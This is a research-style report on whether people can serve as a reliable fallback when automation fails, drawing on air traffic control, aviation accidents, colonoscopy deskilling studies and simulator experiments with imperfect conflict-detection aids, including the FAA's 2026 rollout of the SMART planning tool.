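# Human fallback as a safety layer for AI-supervised systems: the evidence from air traffic control

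## What human fallback means, and how air traffic control is built around it

Human fallback is an arrangement in which a person takes over a task when the automation that normally does it fails. Airline pilots provide it for the autopilot, and plant operators provide it for automatic process control. It is now also important in arguments about artificial intelligence. The reasoning is roughly that an AI system will sometimes fail, in ways nobody can fully list in advance, but is safe enough to use because a person can step in. The European Union's AI Act requires a version of this for high-risk systems, under the name of human oversight. The reasoning matters most for AI-supervised systems, in which automation monitors and directs operations from moment to moment and people stay in reserve.

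Safety engineers would call the person in reserve a safety layer, meaning one of several barriers between a failure and an accident. A layer's value is the share of failures it stops among those that get past the other layers. "A person can step in" is therefore a factual claim about how often people succeed. To succeed, the person has to notice the failure, take over in time, and cope with the situation the automation has left behind.

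In the 1990s, members of the US House aviation subcommittee feared that automation would marginalise controllers and so weaken their ability to provide backup in a disruption. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, asked for a study. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), assumed that some unreliability is inevitable however well engineers design and test a system. It warned planners against changes that would destroy air traffic control's existing ability to recover from failures.

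### Approving, monitoring and standing by

"A human in the loop" can describe at least three different jobs:

- **Approver.** The automation proposes an action, and nothing happens until a person agrees to it.
- **Monitor.** The automation acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene.
- **Standby.** The automation acts by itself and the person attends to other things until an alarm or an obvious breakdown calls them in.

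When the person does nothing, the result depends on their role. If an approver is distracted, the proposal waits, but if a monitor is distracted, the automation's action goes ahead, right or wrong. A standby can't catch a fault unless something raises the alarm, so it matters whether a failure is announced or silent. An announced failure is obvious at once, as when a radar screen goes blank, while a silent failure gives no sign, as when software doesn't detect that two aircraft are on course to collide.

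The NASA researcher Immanuel Barshi (2024) defines the categories a little differently in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*. For Barshi, a person is "in the loop" only when directly controlling the machine, like a controller giving takeoff and landing clearances at a busy airport. Someone "on the loop" supervises automation and must be ready to step in. Someone "out of the loop" has no control or gets no feedback, like the owner of a coffee maker who sets the timer and goes to bed. Barshi considers the supervisory position tricky and the other two fairly easy. Someone who had to supervise the coffee maker overnight would get little sleep, and would need a display of its current state and knowledge of the sequence of states it goes through.

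Approvers have no obvious place in this scheme, and one of Barshi's examples suggests that a job title is a poor guide to where someone belongs in it. Airline dispatchers increasingly work with flight plans from neural networks that weigh winds, aircraft weight, landing slots, crew hours and passenger connections together. Barshi puts these dispatchers out of the loop because the process is mostly opaque to them, so even someone with the power to approve a plan can have little basis for refusing it.

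Barshi's example of failed supervision is Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after the airliner strayed off its route. According to Barshi, part of the likely cause was that the pilots did not recognise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in "heading mode" and never switched to "navigation mode". The crew were trained, awake and in their seats while the automation kept flying the aircraft smoothly in the wrong direction. The next section covers a theory of why people find this kind of monitoring so hard.

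### How controllers keep aircraft apart

En-route control handles aircraft cruising between the airspace around one airport and the airspace around the next. A control centre divides its airspace into sectors, blocks with fixed sides, a floor and a ceiling. Each sector normally has its own radio frequency and a radar controller, who watches the aircraft on a display and talks to their crews. In busy sectors, a second controller often plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. When an aircraft nears the sector boundary, the radar controller hands it over to the next sector and tells the crew to change frequency.

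The radar controller's main duty is to keep aircraft separated by a minimum distance, which en route is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either one is enough, so two aircraft can cross at the same point on the map if one is 1,000 feet above the other. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation if neither aircraft changes course, speed or height. Most conflicts, left alone, would end with two aircraft passing closer than the rules allow but not colliding, but a controller cannot safely wait to find out which ones would end in a collision.

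The time available can be less than four minutes. Two jets flying towards each other at the same height, each with a ground speed of 450 knots, close at 15 nautical miles a minute. If they are 60 miles apart, they will break the 5-mile minimum in 3 minutes and 40 seconds and meet 20 seconds later.

To resolve a conflict, the controller issues a clearance, which authorises the crew to make a change such as climbing to a given level or turning to a given heading. The controller usually speaks it over the radio. The pilot reads it back, the controller listens for mistakes, and the crew then enters the change into the autopilot or flies it by hand. In some airspace, controllers can send routine clearances as text messages. The controller does not operate the aircraft directly in either case. A spoken clearance takes some seconds to deliver, the aircraft takes more time to respond, and every crew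 in the sector shares one frequency.

A controller has to plan ahead. According to the National Research Council panel, controllers keep their "big picture" up to date by planning the flow of aircraft and checking what they see against those plans. Researchers call this picture situation awareness, meaning a controller's current understanding of the traffic and what it will do next. A person taking over from automation needs the same picture and may have to build it from nothing.

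### The layers, from days ahead to the last seconds

The radar controller is one of several protections that keep aircraft separated. The main ones come into play at different times, and the times below are typical but vary between countries and systems.

| Layer | Time before aircraft would meet | What it does | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-flow limits | Hours or days | Delay or reroute flights so that no sector receives more aircraft than its controllers can handle | Traffic managers and airlines |
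| The controller's planning | Many minutes | Arranges routes and heights so that most conflicts never form | Sector controllers |
| Conflict-detection tools | Up to about 20 minutes | Project flight paths forward and list the pairs that may come too close | Sector controllers |
| Short-term conflict alert | About 2 minutes or less | Flashes or sounds a warning at the controller's display | Radar controller |
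| TCAS | Less than a minute | Warns the crews, then directs them to climb or descend | Pilots |

The short-term conflict alert runs on computers on the ground. It projects the recent tracks of aircraft a short way into the future and warns when two of them are about to lose separation, or already have. It is meant to catch conflicts that planning missed. The controller still has to choose a clearance to resolve the conflict and get it to a pilot.

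The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) in the cockpit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates from the replies how soon they could meet. A first warning helps the crew look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory". When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Pilots must follow the advisory even if a controller has instructed them otherwise. The autopilot can fly the manoeuvre on some newer Airbus types, but on most airliners the pilot flies it by hand.

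Two features of this arrangement affect how much protection it gives. First, the machines predict and warn, but a controller or pilot nearly always has to take the action. Second, the ground layers share much of their information. The controller's display, the conflict-detection tool and the short-term conflict alert all use surveillance data, so one bad track or failed computer can weaken several of them at once. TCAS avoids this problem because it works directly between aircraft, but it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder has failed.

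Having fewer aircraft in the air also protects controllers when equipment breaks down. The National Research Council panel said that safety in an equipment failure depends on the skills of controllers and pilots, with reduced traffic making the job manageable. The FAA reduced traffic in this way on 13 November 2026, when a technical problem led it to hold departures across the country, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop* page. The stop lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), whose sources blamed a network update that set off a reboot and a crash.

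### What machines do today, and where AI has arrived

Computers in a control centre combine radar and other position reports into tracks, pass flight data from sector to sector, predict conflicts and sound alerts. Controllers decide what to do about a conflict and issue the clearance. Centres today do not use automated separation assurance, in which the automation would both detect and resolve conflicts, to separate airliners.

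The evidence on how people take over from automated separation comes from experiments and simulations, many of them with working or retired controllers at realistic displays. Real outages also provide evidence, but it is biased. When a system fails in a control centre today, the person who copes with the failure was directing the same aircraft a minute earlier, whereas someone taking over from automated separation would not have been.

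AI has entered the American system through flow planning, the layer furthest from a collision. In June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence, whose software already helps airline dispatchers, a contract worth $875 million over 12 years, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announcement describes the two connected products the contract covers. Flow Management Data and Services is to be the new technical backbone of the Command Center, the national office that balances demand for airspace against capacity. SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, works inside it and predicts congestion so that planners can adjust schedules and routes before departure.

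The FAA also says SMART finds "potential conflicts", a phrase that could mislead. In the same announcement, the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, spoke of "scheduling conflicts" that become delays, not of two aircraft about to lose separation. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the system a "planning layer" and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

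Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described the general policy on 15 September, saying that AI would come as "a slow roll into the airspace" and would "provide information" to controllers. The aviation journalist Matt Ryan, in *Duffy* (2026), took this to mean that AI would not initially make operational decisions independently. In the quoted remarks, Duffy made no promise about later stages.

SMART went into limited use around Washington, D.C., six days later. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, as Ryan reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026). On 10 November the FAA announced SMART's extension to all 22 en-route centres. According to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026), FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send proposals to the Command Center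 in Virginia. The Command Center forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them.

The people around SMART are approvers, and they work in favourable conditions. They can have hours or days to think, and a poor recommendation would first show up as delay or an overloaded sector, with all the other layers still in place. Even so, the rollout has met resistance. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reported doubts about whether a tool for airline dispatchers can scale up to all US airspace. On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the system until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART would have to meet before going nationwide. The FAA expanded SMART nationwide 50 days after its launch,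 and Ryan noted that the announcement of the expansion did not address the questions about testing and training.

In early results, the FAA reports that 180 flights were rerouted over seven weeks, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. The total saving was 30 hours of flying time, in a country that handles tens of thousands of flights a day. These figures measure efficiency and don't show whether safety improved or worsened. The FAA fact sheet may be more relevant to human fallback, because it lists support for growth and fuller use of existing airspace among the benefits. If better planning puts more aircraft in the same airspace, controllers will have more of them to handle when something fails.

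### Why air traffic control is a demanding and fair test

Air traffic control is a demanding test of human fallback because aircraft already in the air have to keep flying. A controller who takes over must start keeping them separated immediately, whereas an operator can halt a production line or a trading system and work out what went wrong. The National Research Council panel also listed detecting subtle and infrequent events as a weakness of skilled controllers, and silent failures of good automation are likely to be subtle and infrequent.

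Air traffic control is a fair test of human fallback because controllers are about as well prepared as any organisation could expect. They are licensed or certified, and they qualify for the particular positions they work. American trainees learn in the classroom and then mostly on live traffic, under close supervision by experienced controllers. All controllers must be ready for equipment failures, bad weather and pilots who do not comply, and centres have procedures for the loss of radar or radio. The panel found a "remarkably good safety record" despite ageing equipment. Incidents are also well recorded. Centres keep radar and voice recordings, and by 1997 the FAA had a tool called SATORI that replayed the two in sync, so reviewers could see and hear what the controller had.

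However, the same panel reported that staff cuts could leave fully qualified controllers without time for refresher training or training on new equipment.

Findings of poor recovery in control rooms also apply to other fields more readily than findings of good recovery. If controllers recover well from a failure, the ground stop and TCAS may be part of the reason, and an AI system in a hospital or a bank may have no equivalent of either. A poor recovery gives little reason to expect better in other industries, where few of the people named as the human fallback have anything like a controller's training or daily practice.

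## The ironies of automation: how automation weakens the person who must replace it

Supervising automation is hard partly because of how automation affects the supervisor. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London. It deals mainly with process industries, where automatic equipment runs a plant and an operator takes over when conditions become abnormal. Bainbridge called her findings ironies because designers automate to remove the human operator but end up with an operator whose job is harder and more important.

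### Why the operator gets worse as the automation gets better

Designers often regard operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can. Bainbridge pointed out that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to how anyone would do them.

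Part of the operator's remaining job is to watch the automation for faults. Bainbridge cited laboratory research on vigilance as evidence that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the automation instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

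Checking the automation's decisions is harder still. Companies install computers that decide faster than a person and take more into account, so the operator can't keep up with every decision and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has a poor basis even for judging the results. Barshi's airline dispatchers, who receive flight plans from an opaque neural network, are in much the same position.

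The operator must also be able to take over, and the skills this takes fade without use. Experienced operators bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades as well, since people learn how a plant behaves by adjusting it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have the same skills.

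Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process, like the controller's picture of the traffic. According to Bainbridge, operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm can't do this and must act on very little information.

Barry Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, described a cruise ship accident in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). The second mate had just taken over the watch when the ship began turning much more sharply than it should. He switched off the automated navigation system and steered by hand, which set off a series of growing swings. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The second mate didn't know that two senior officers had entered unsuitable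 settings before leaving the bridge.

As in that case, when an operator has to take over from the automation, something is probably wrong with the process, and controlling it will take unusual actions. The operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be out of practice and overloaded. Better automation makes the problem worse because faults are rarer, so the operator has fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

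### Bainbridge's remedies and their limits

Bainbridge preferred automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. If a process can fail within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. She thought that nobody should build such a process if they couldn't make the response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She gave an aircraft in flight as an example of something that can't be shut down and so has to be stabilised. When failures develop more slowly, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised very thoroughly on a realistic simulator.

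To help with monitoring, she recommended alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Strauch described a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot corrected more and more for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a steep spiralling dive, and the pilots regained control only seconds before it would have hit the sea.

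Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if manual control was impossible. But she noted that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures can't cover every case either, and too many flashing lights confuse people. Causing artificial failures to keep operators alert would make them distrust the system. In one experiment she cited, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

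Bainbridge thought people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, but are less effective under time pressure.

### Evidence on monitoring

Bainbridge called effective monitoring for rare faults "humanly impossible", a stronger claim than the vigilance research she relied on supports. In the best-known experiment from that research, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour but still caught most of them. That decline is serious if a single miss can cause an accident. The task was also much simpler than supervising a plant or a sector of airspace.

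Strauch cites more direct evidence from an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel. People who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller, even though the monitors had less to do.

Three airline accidents that Strauch reviewed suggest that boredom isn't the only cause. In each, the pilots were relying on an autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong:

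- In New York in 1984, a DC-10 landed about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway.
- Near Amsterdam in 2009, a Boeing 737 slowed to 107 knots when the pilots had selected 144, and crashed.
- In San Francisco in 2013, a Boeing 777 struck the edge of the runway about 20 knots below its selected speed of 132.

The autothrottle malfunctioned in the first two cases. In San Francisco it had switched to a mode that no longer controlled speed, and the pilots didn't know. A landing approach is short and busy, so these lapses can't have come from watching an uneventful display for half an hour. They fit better with another of Bainbridge's points, that people stop checking automation that has worked well for a long time. Accident reports can't show how common the lapse is, because nobody counts the approaches on which pilots notice the wrong speed and correct it.

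### Evidence on skill loss from colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. Doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others, depending on the date.

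The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors.

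However, other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, counting those with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustments missed. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and listed seasonal variation among the possible explanations.

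The study's own figures add to the doubt, because doctors using AI in the later period had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than their earlier rate without it. Since AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average in 20 randomised trials, the patients or the working conditions may well have changed too. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some of the benefit seen in trials came from doctors in the comparison group getting worse without AI.

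If AI did cause the drop, disuse is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did almost half their examinations without AI, and three months is short compared with careers averaging more than 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Such a change could happen much faster than the loss of skill Bainbridge described.

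In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors perform after AI assistance is removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
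| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The researchers suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary and disappear after AI is removed. But the experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. The final figures also average over many examinations, typically 100 or more for each experienced doctor, which could hide poor performance at the start. The start matters most for human fallback, because a person who takes over from failed automation has to perform well immediately.

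Longer exposure has not produced a clear decline either. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, although doctors' skills may change over three years for other reasons. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the result reassuring. In all these studies, doctors kept operating the camera and searching for growths themselves. Controllers working under automated separation assurance would lose much more of their practice, so the colonoscopy results can't rule out a larger effect on them.

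### The lumberjack effect

How well people cope when automation fails may depend on how much it was doing. Automation can take on any of four stages of a task: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises as machines take on later stages or do more within a stage. A tool that lists conflicts has a lower degree of automation than one that also chooses how to resolve them.

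In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and colleagues summarise their meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. While the automation worked, a higher degree of automation went with better performance and a lower workload. A higher degree also went with poorer situation awareness, and with worse performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

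The 18 experiments used different tasks and measures, so the analysts compared rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation and again by results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, from +1 for perfect agreement to −1 for opposite orders. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for return to manual, the person's performance after taking over. These averages measure how consistently performance rose or fell as automation increased, not how large the changes were.

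Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a return to manual control, and five of those found that it got worse as the degree of automation rose. The decline looked steepest where automation went from interpreting information to choosing actions, with an average of −0.90, but only two experiments provided data for that figure. If the finding holds, it matters for air traffic control because today's tools mostly predict conflicts, while automated separation would also choose the response.

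Most of the participants were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four showed little sign of the pattern. Only one of the four, a study of en-route controllers, measured performance after a return to manual control, and it found no difference between degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the effect may hold for simple work but doubt that it can be generalized to complex systems.

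They also question whether "degree" is a useful measure. Several airlines wrote policies based on fixed levels of cockpit automation and later dropped them. Pilots combine the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning then tested the effect with licensed nuclear operators, who worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

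Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the computer support kept working. A working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve, but this shows little about how they cope when the aid itself fails. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

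The objection about the valve is convincing, so the nuclear experiment was not a test of human fallback. But the objection doesn't fill the gap that Jamieson and Skraaning identified. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis included few professionals doing realistic work, and they consider it an open question whether the effect applies to complex workplaces.

### Why accidents can fall while the fallback gets weaker

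Strauch argued that Bainbridge's ironies were still unresolved after more than three decades, and added new ones. Automation can hide a lack of skill as well as cause it. One airline captain, who had failed two qualifying flight tests before passing each on the second attempt, usually flew instrument approaches on autopilot. On a snowy night in 1994, the autopilot held the flight path correctly, but the captain had to control the speed himself and let it fall until the aircraft stalled. Manufacturers also keep adding functions, often more than airlines can reasonably train pilots to use. The airline in the San Francisco crash discouraged its pilots from flying by hand even occasionally, which ruled out one of Bainbridge's main remedies.

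Yet Strauch noted that accidents had become rarer in aviation, oil refining and nuclear power. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States, but by the time he wrote, some years passed without a fatal one. He partly credited more reliable hardware and software, along with better procedures, oversight and training.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how both trends can be true. Suppose automation fails once in 1,000 hours and the operator recovers from 90% of the failures. An accident then happens about once in 10,000 hours. An improved version fails once in 100,000 hours, but the operator is now out of practice and recovers from only half of them. Accidents fall to one in 200,000 hours, so the system is 20 times safer, even though the operator is five times as likely to fail in an emergency. A good overall safety record is therefore weak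 evidence that the human fallback works.

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the argument from automation to training, procedures and design. They believe that designers always work from an imagined version of a job, and that people make systems work by adapting to whatever the designers missed. For example, hospital staff using new monitoring equipment in heart operations developed an elaborate set-up routine that they repeated before each case to get a usable display.

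Hollnagel and Dekker also reject the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged, which they say Bainbridge did not address explicitly. If they are right, automating a controller's routine work could remove small adjustments that controllers make but nobody has written down. Their essay is conceptual and does not measure how much this matters.

Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect automation to weaken the person who must take over when it fails, but we can't use her argument to predict by how much in a particular job. She wrote that the right solution depends on factors such as the complexity of the process, how fast it changes, how quickly and how often the automation fails, how easily people can shut the process down, and the qualities of the operator. En-route traffic moves fast and nobody can easily stop it, but controllers are unusually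 well trained. Only tests with controllers can settle whether their training makes up for these difficulties.

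## Noticing that the automation has failed

Before controllers can take over, they have to know that something has gone wrong. They can easily see an announced failure, such as a blank radar screen. But when a failure is silent, such as when the software never detects a conflict, the display looks the same as it would if there were no conflict.

When the software misses a conflict without any sign of trouble, the controller can discover the failure only by finding the conflict, which was the software's job. Eight aircraft make 28 possible pairs, and 15 make 105. Controllers can rule out many pairs quickly by height or direction, but for the rest they have to picture where both aircraft will be several minutes later. They also have little reason to look hard, because the software has not alerted them to a problem. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated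 output, or the absence of an alert, without checking it.

An FAA laboratory experiment compared how well people notice a fault marked on the display and a conflict they have to work out for themselves. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. Occasionally, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude on the display, indicating a faulty transponder. The students never missed the Xs, and their reactions did not slow significantly over the session. At other times, two aircraft on the same flight path reached the same altitude, which a student could discover only by comparing numbers. Students without a computer aid took an average of 19.8 seconds to notice this in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second.

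### Detection with an aid and without one

A controller who relies on an aid may stop looking for conflicts, and would then be more likely to overlook one the aid misses than a controller who never had an aid.

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share decisions about separation with controllers. In the first experiment, a reliable aid for dealing with conflicts between aircraft improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked manually. This is the most direct evidence against assuming that a skilled person will catch what the automation misses, but it comes from a simulator and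 from performance on one particular conflict.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied controllers in traffic where some aircraft manoeuvred freely and were no longer the controllers' responsibility. With a reliable aid, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than by hand. With an imperfect aid, they performed significantly worse. Their performance tended to be worse when the aid missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, but the difference was marginal.

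Rovira and Parasuraman also recorded where the controllers looked, and found that the aid's faults made no measurable difference to eye movements to the freely manoeuvring aircraft. Eye movements are limited evidence of attention, however, because someone can look at two aircraft in turn without working out that their paths will meet.

In a 2010 paper, the same two researchers again tested certified controllers and compared imperfect aids with no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) calculated the sizes of the effects in *Separation Management*, an FAA review of imperfect aids. One aid missed a third of the conflicts and never raised a false alarm. Controllers performed only 0.07 standard deviations better with it than with no aid. The other aid caught every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. Controllers performed 0.49 standard deviations better with it than with no aid.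 One possible reason the first aid helped so little is that controllers did worse on the conflicts it missed, which cancelled out most of the gain on the others.

Thackray and Touchstone expected to find the same harm in their students but mostly didn't. Half of the 40 students had an aid that announced when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. The aid missed two conflicts for each student, one in the first half-hour and one near the end of the session. Students with the aid found 35 of these 40 conflicts, and students without it found 36.

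The aided students were slow to notice the conflict at the first failure, taking 28.2 seconds on average against 14.1 seconds for students without an aid. By the last failure, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, too close to count as a real difference. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students had slowed down, while the aided students were only slightly faster than before. No student missed a conflict entirely until the last half-hour, when 5 of the 20 aided students and 4 of the 20 unaided students did.

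With so few observations, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Thackray and Touchstone had also told the aided students that the computer would miss some conflicts, and that an important part of their task was to act as its backup. They thought this might have kept the students motivated. If so, people may be able to stay alert when backing up an imperfect aid, at least when someone has just told them to expect failures and the session lasts two hours.

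### Pointing out conflicts and resolving them

If the lumberjack effect holds, people should be slower to notice failures in automation that resolves conflicts than in automation that only points them out. Several experiments have compared the two.

*Less automation better for controllers* (Wood, 2009) reports an experiment in which Arathi Sethumadhavan, then a doctoral student at Texas Tech University, trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator. One group had colour-coded altitudes, a second had possible collisions highlighted, a third received recommendations for avoiding them, and a fourth had automation that resolved them. Sethumadhavan froze the simulation at random moments and asked participants to recreate the traffic from memory. The group with only colour-coded altitudes did far better than the other three. The groups with more automation were also less able to detect collisions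 when the automation failed.

Sethumadhavan expected one failure to make people more cautious, so she had the automation fail again in another scenario. The groups with more automation still had poorer situation awareness and were slower to notice the failure.

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of similar experiments. For *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues had 204 students each control a simulated sector for three half-hour sessions. The students accepted aircraft entering the sector, handed over aircraft leaving it and prevented conflicts. The sessions contained 30 conflicts and 18 near-misses, in which two aircraft came close but stayed far enough apart.

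For half the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths. The students had to judge which pairs were real conflicts and send one aircraft in each conflict 1,000 feet higher. For the other half, the automation sent the aircraft higher itself and recorded the climb in a log. It failed on the same six conflicts in both groups, by not highlighting the pair in the first group and by not moving either aircraft in the second. Nothing on the screen showed that it had failed.

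The students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than those who had only highlighting to deal with the conflicts the automation missed. In that time, two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each get about 3 nautical miles closer, more than half of the 5-mile minimum separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. The students who had only highlighting raised more false alarms, perhaps partly because they made more of the judgements themselves.

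The results so far favour automation that leaves more of the work to people. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) complicates this. Its 192 participants had highlighting, automatic resolution or both, and the automation failed only once. The table compares how many participants in each group missed the failure, with the group that had only automatic resolution as the baseline.

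| Automation provided | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution only | Resolution | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, it helped people catch a failure of the automatic resolution 23.6 seconds faster than the baseline group. A highlighted pair of aircraft that nobody had moved apart was easy to see. But when the highlighting failed, people missed far more conflicts than if they had never had it. Bowden and colleagues think the participants relied too heavily on it to show them where to look.

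Highlighting alone produced the most misses even though it was the lower degree of automation, which is contrary to the lumberjack effect. This result also seems to conflict with Griffiths and colleagues, who found no significant difference in misses between similar kinds of automation. The number of failures may explain the disagreement. Griffiths's students saw the highlighting fail six times in 90 minutes, so they had a chance to learn that an unmarked pair might still be a conflict. Bowden's participants had no such chance, and neither would a controller facing a rare failure in service. This should worry designers of today's tools, because most of those tools only point out conflicts.

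Bowden's experiment is also relevant to using one automated tool to expose the failures of another. The second tool helps only if it keeps working when the first fails. Tools that use the same surveillance data could well fail together. Neither would then reveal the failure, and people would be less watchful than if they had only one tool.

### Trust, workload and skill

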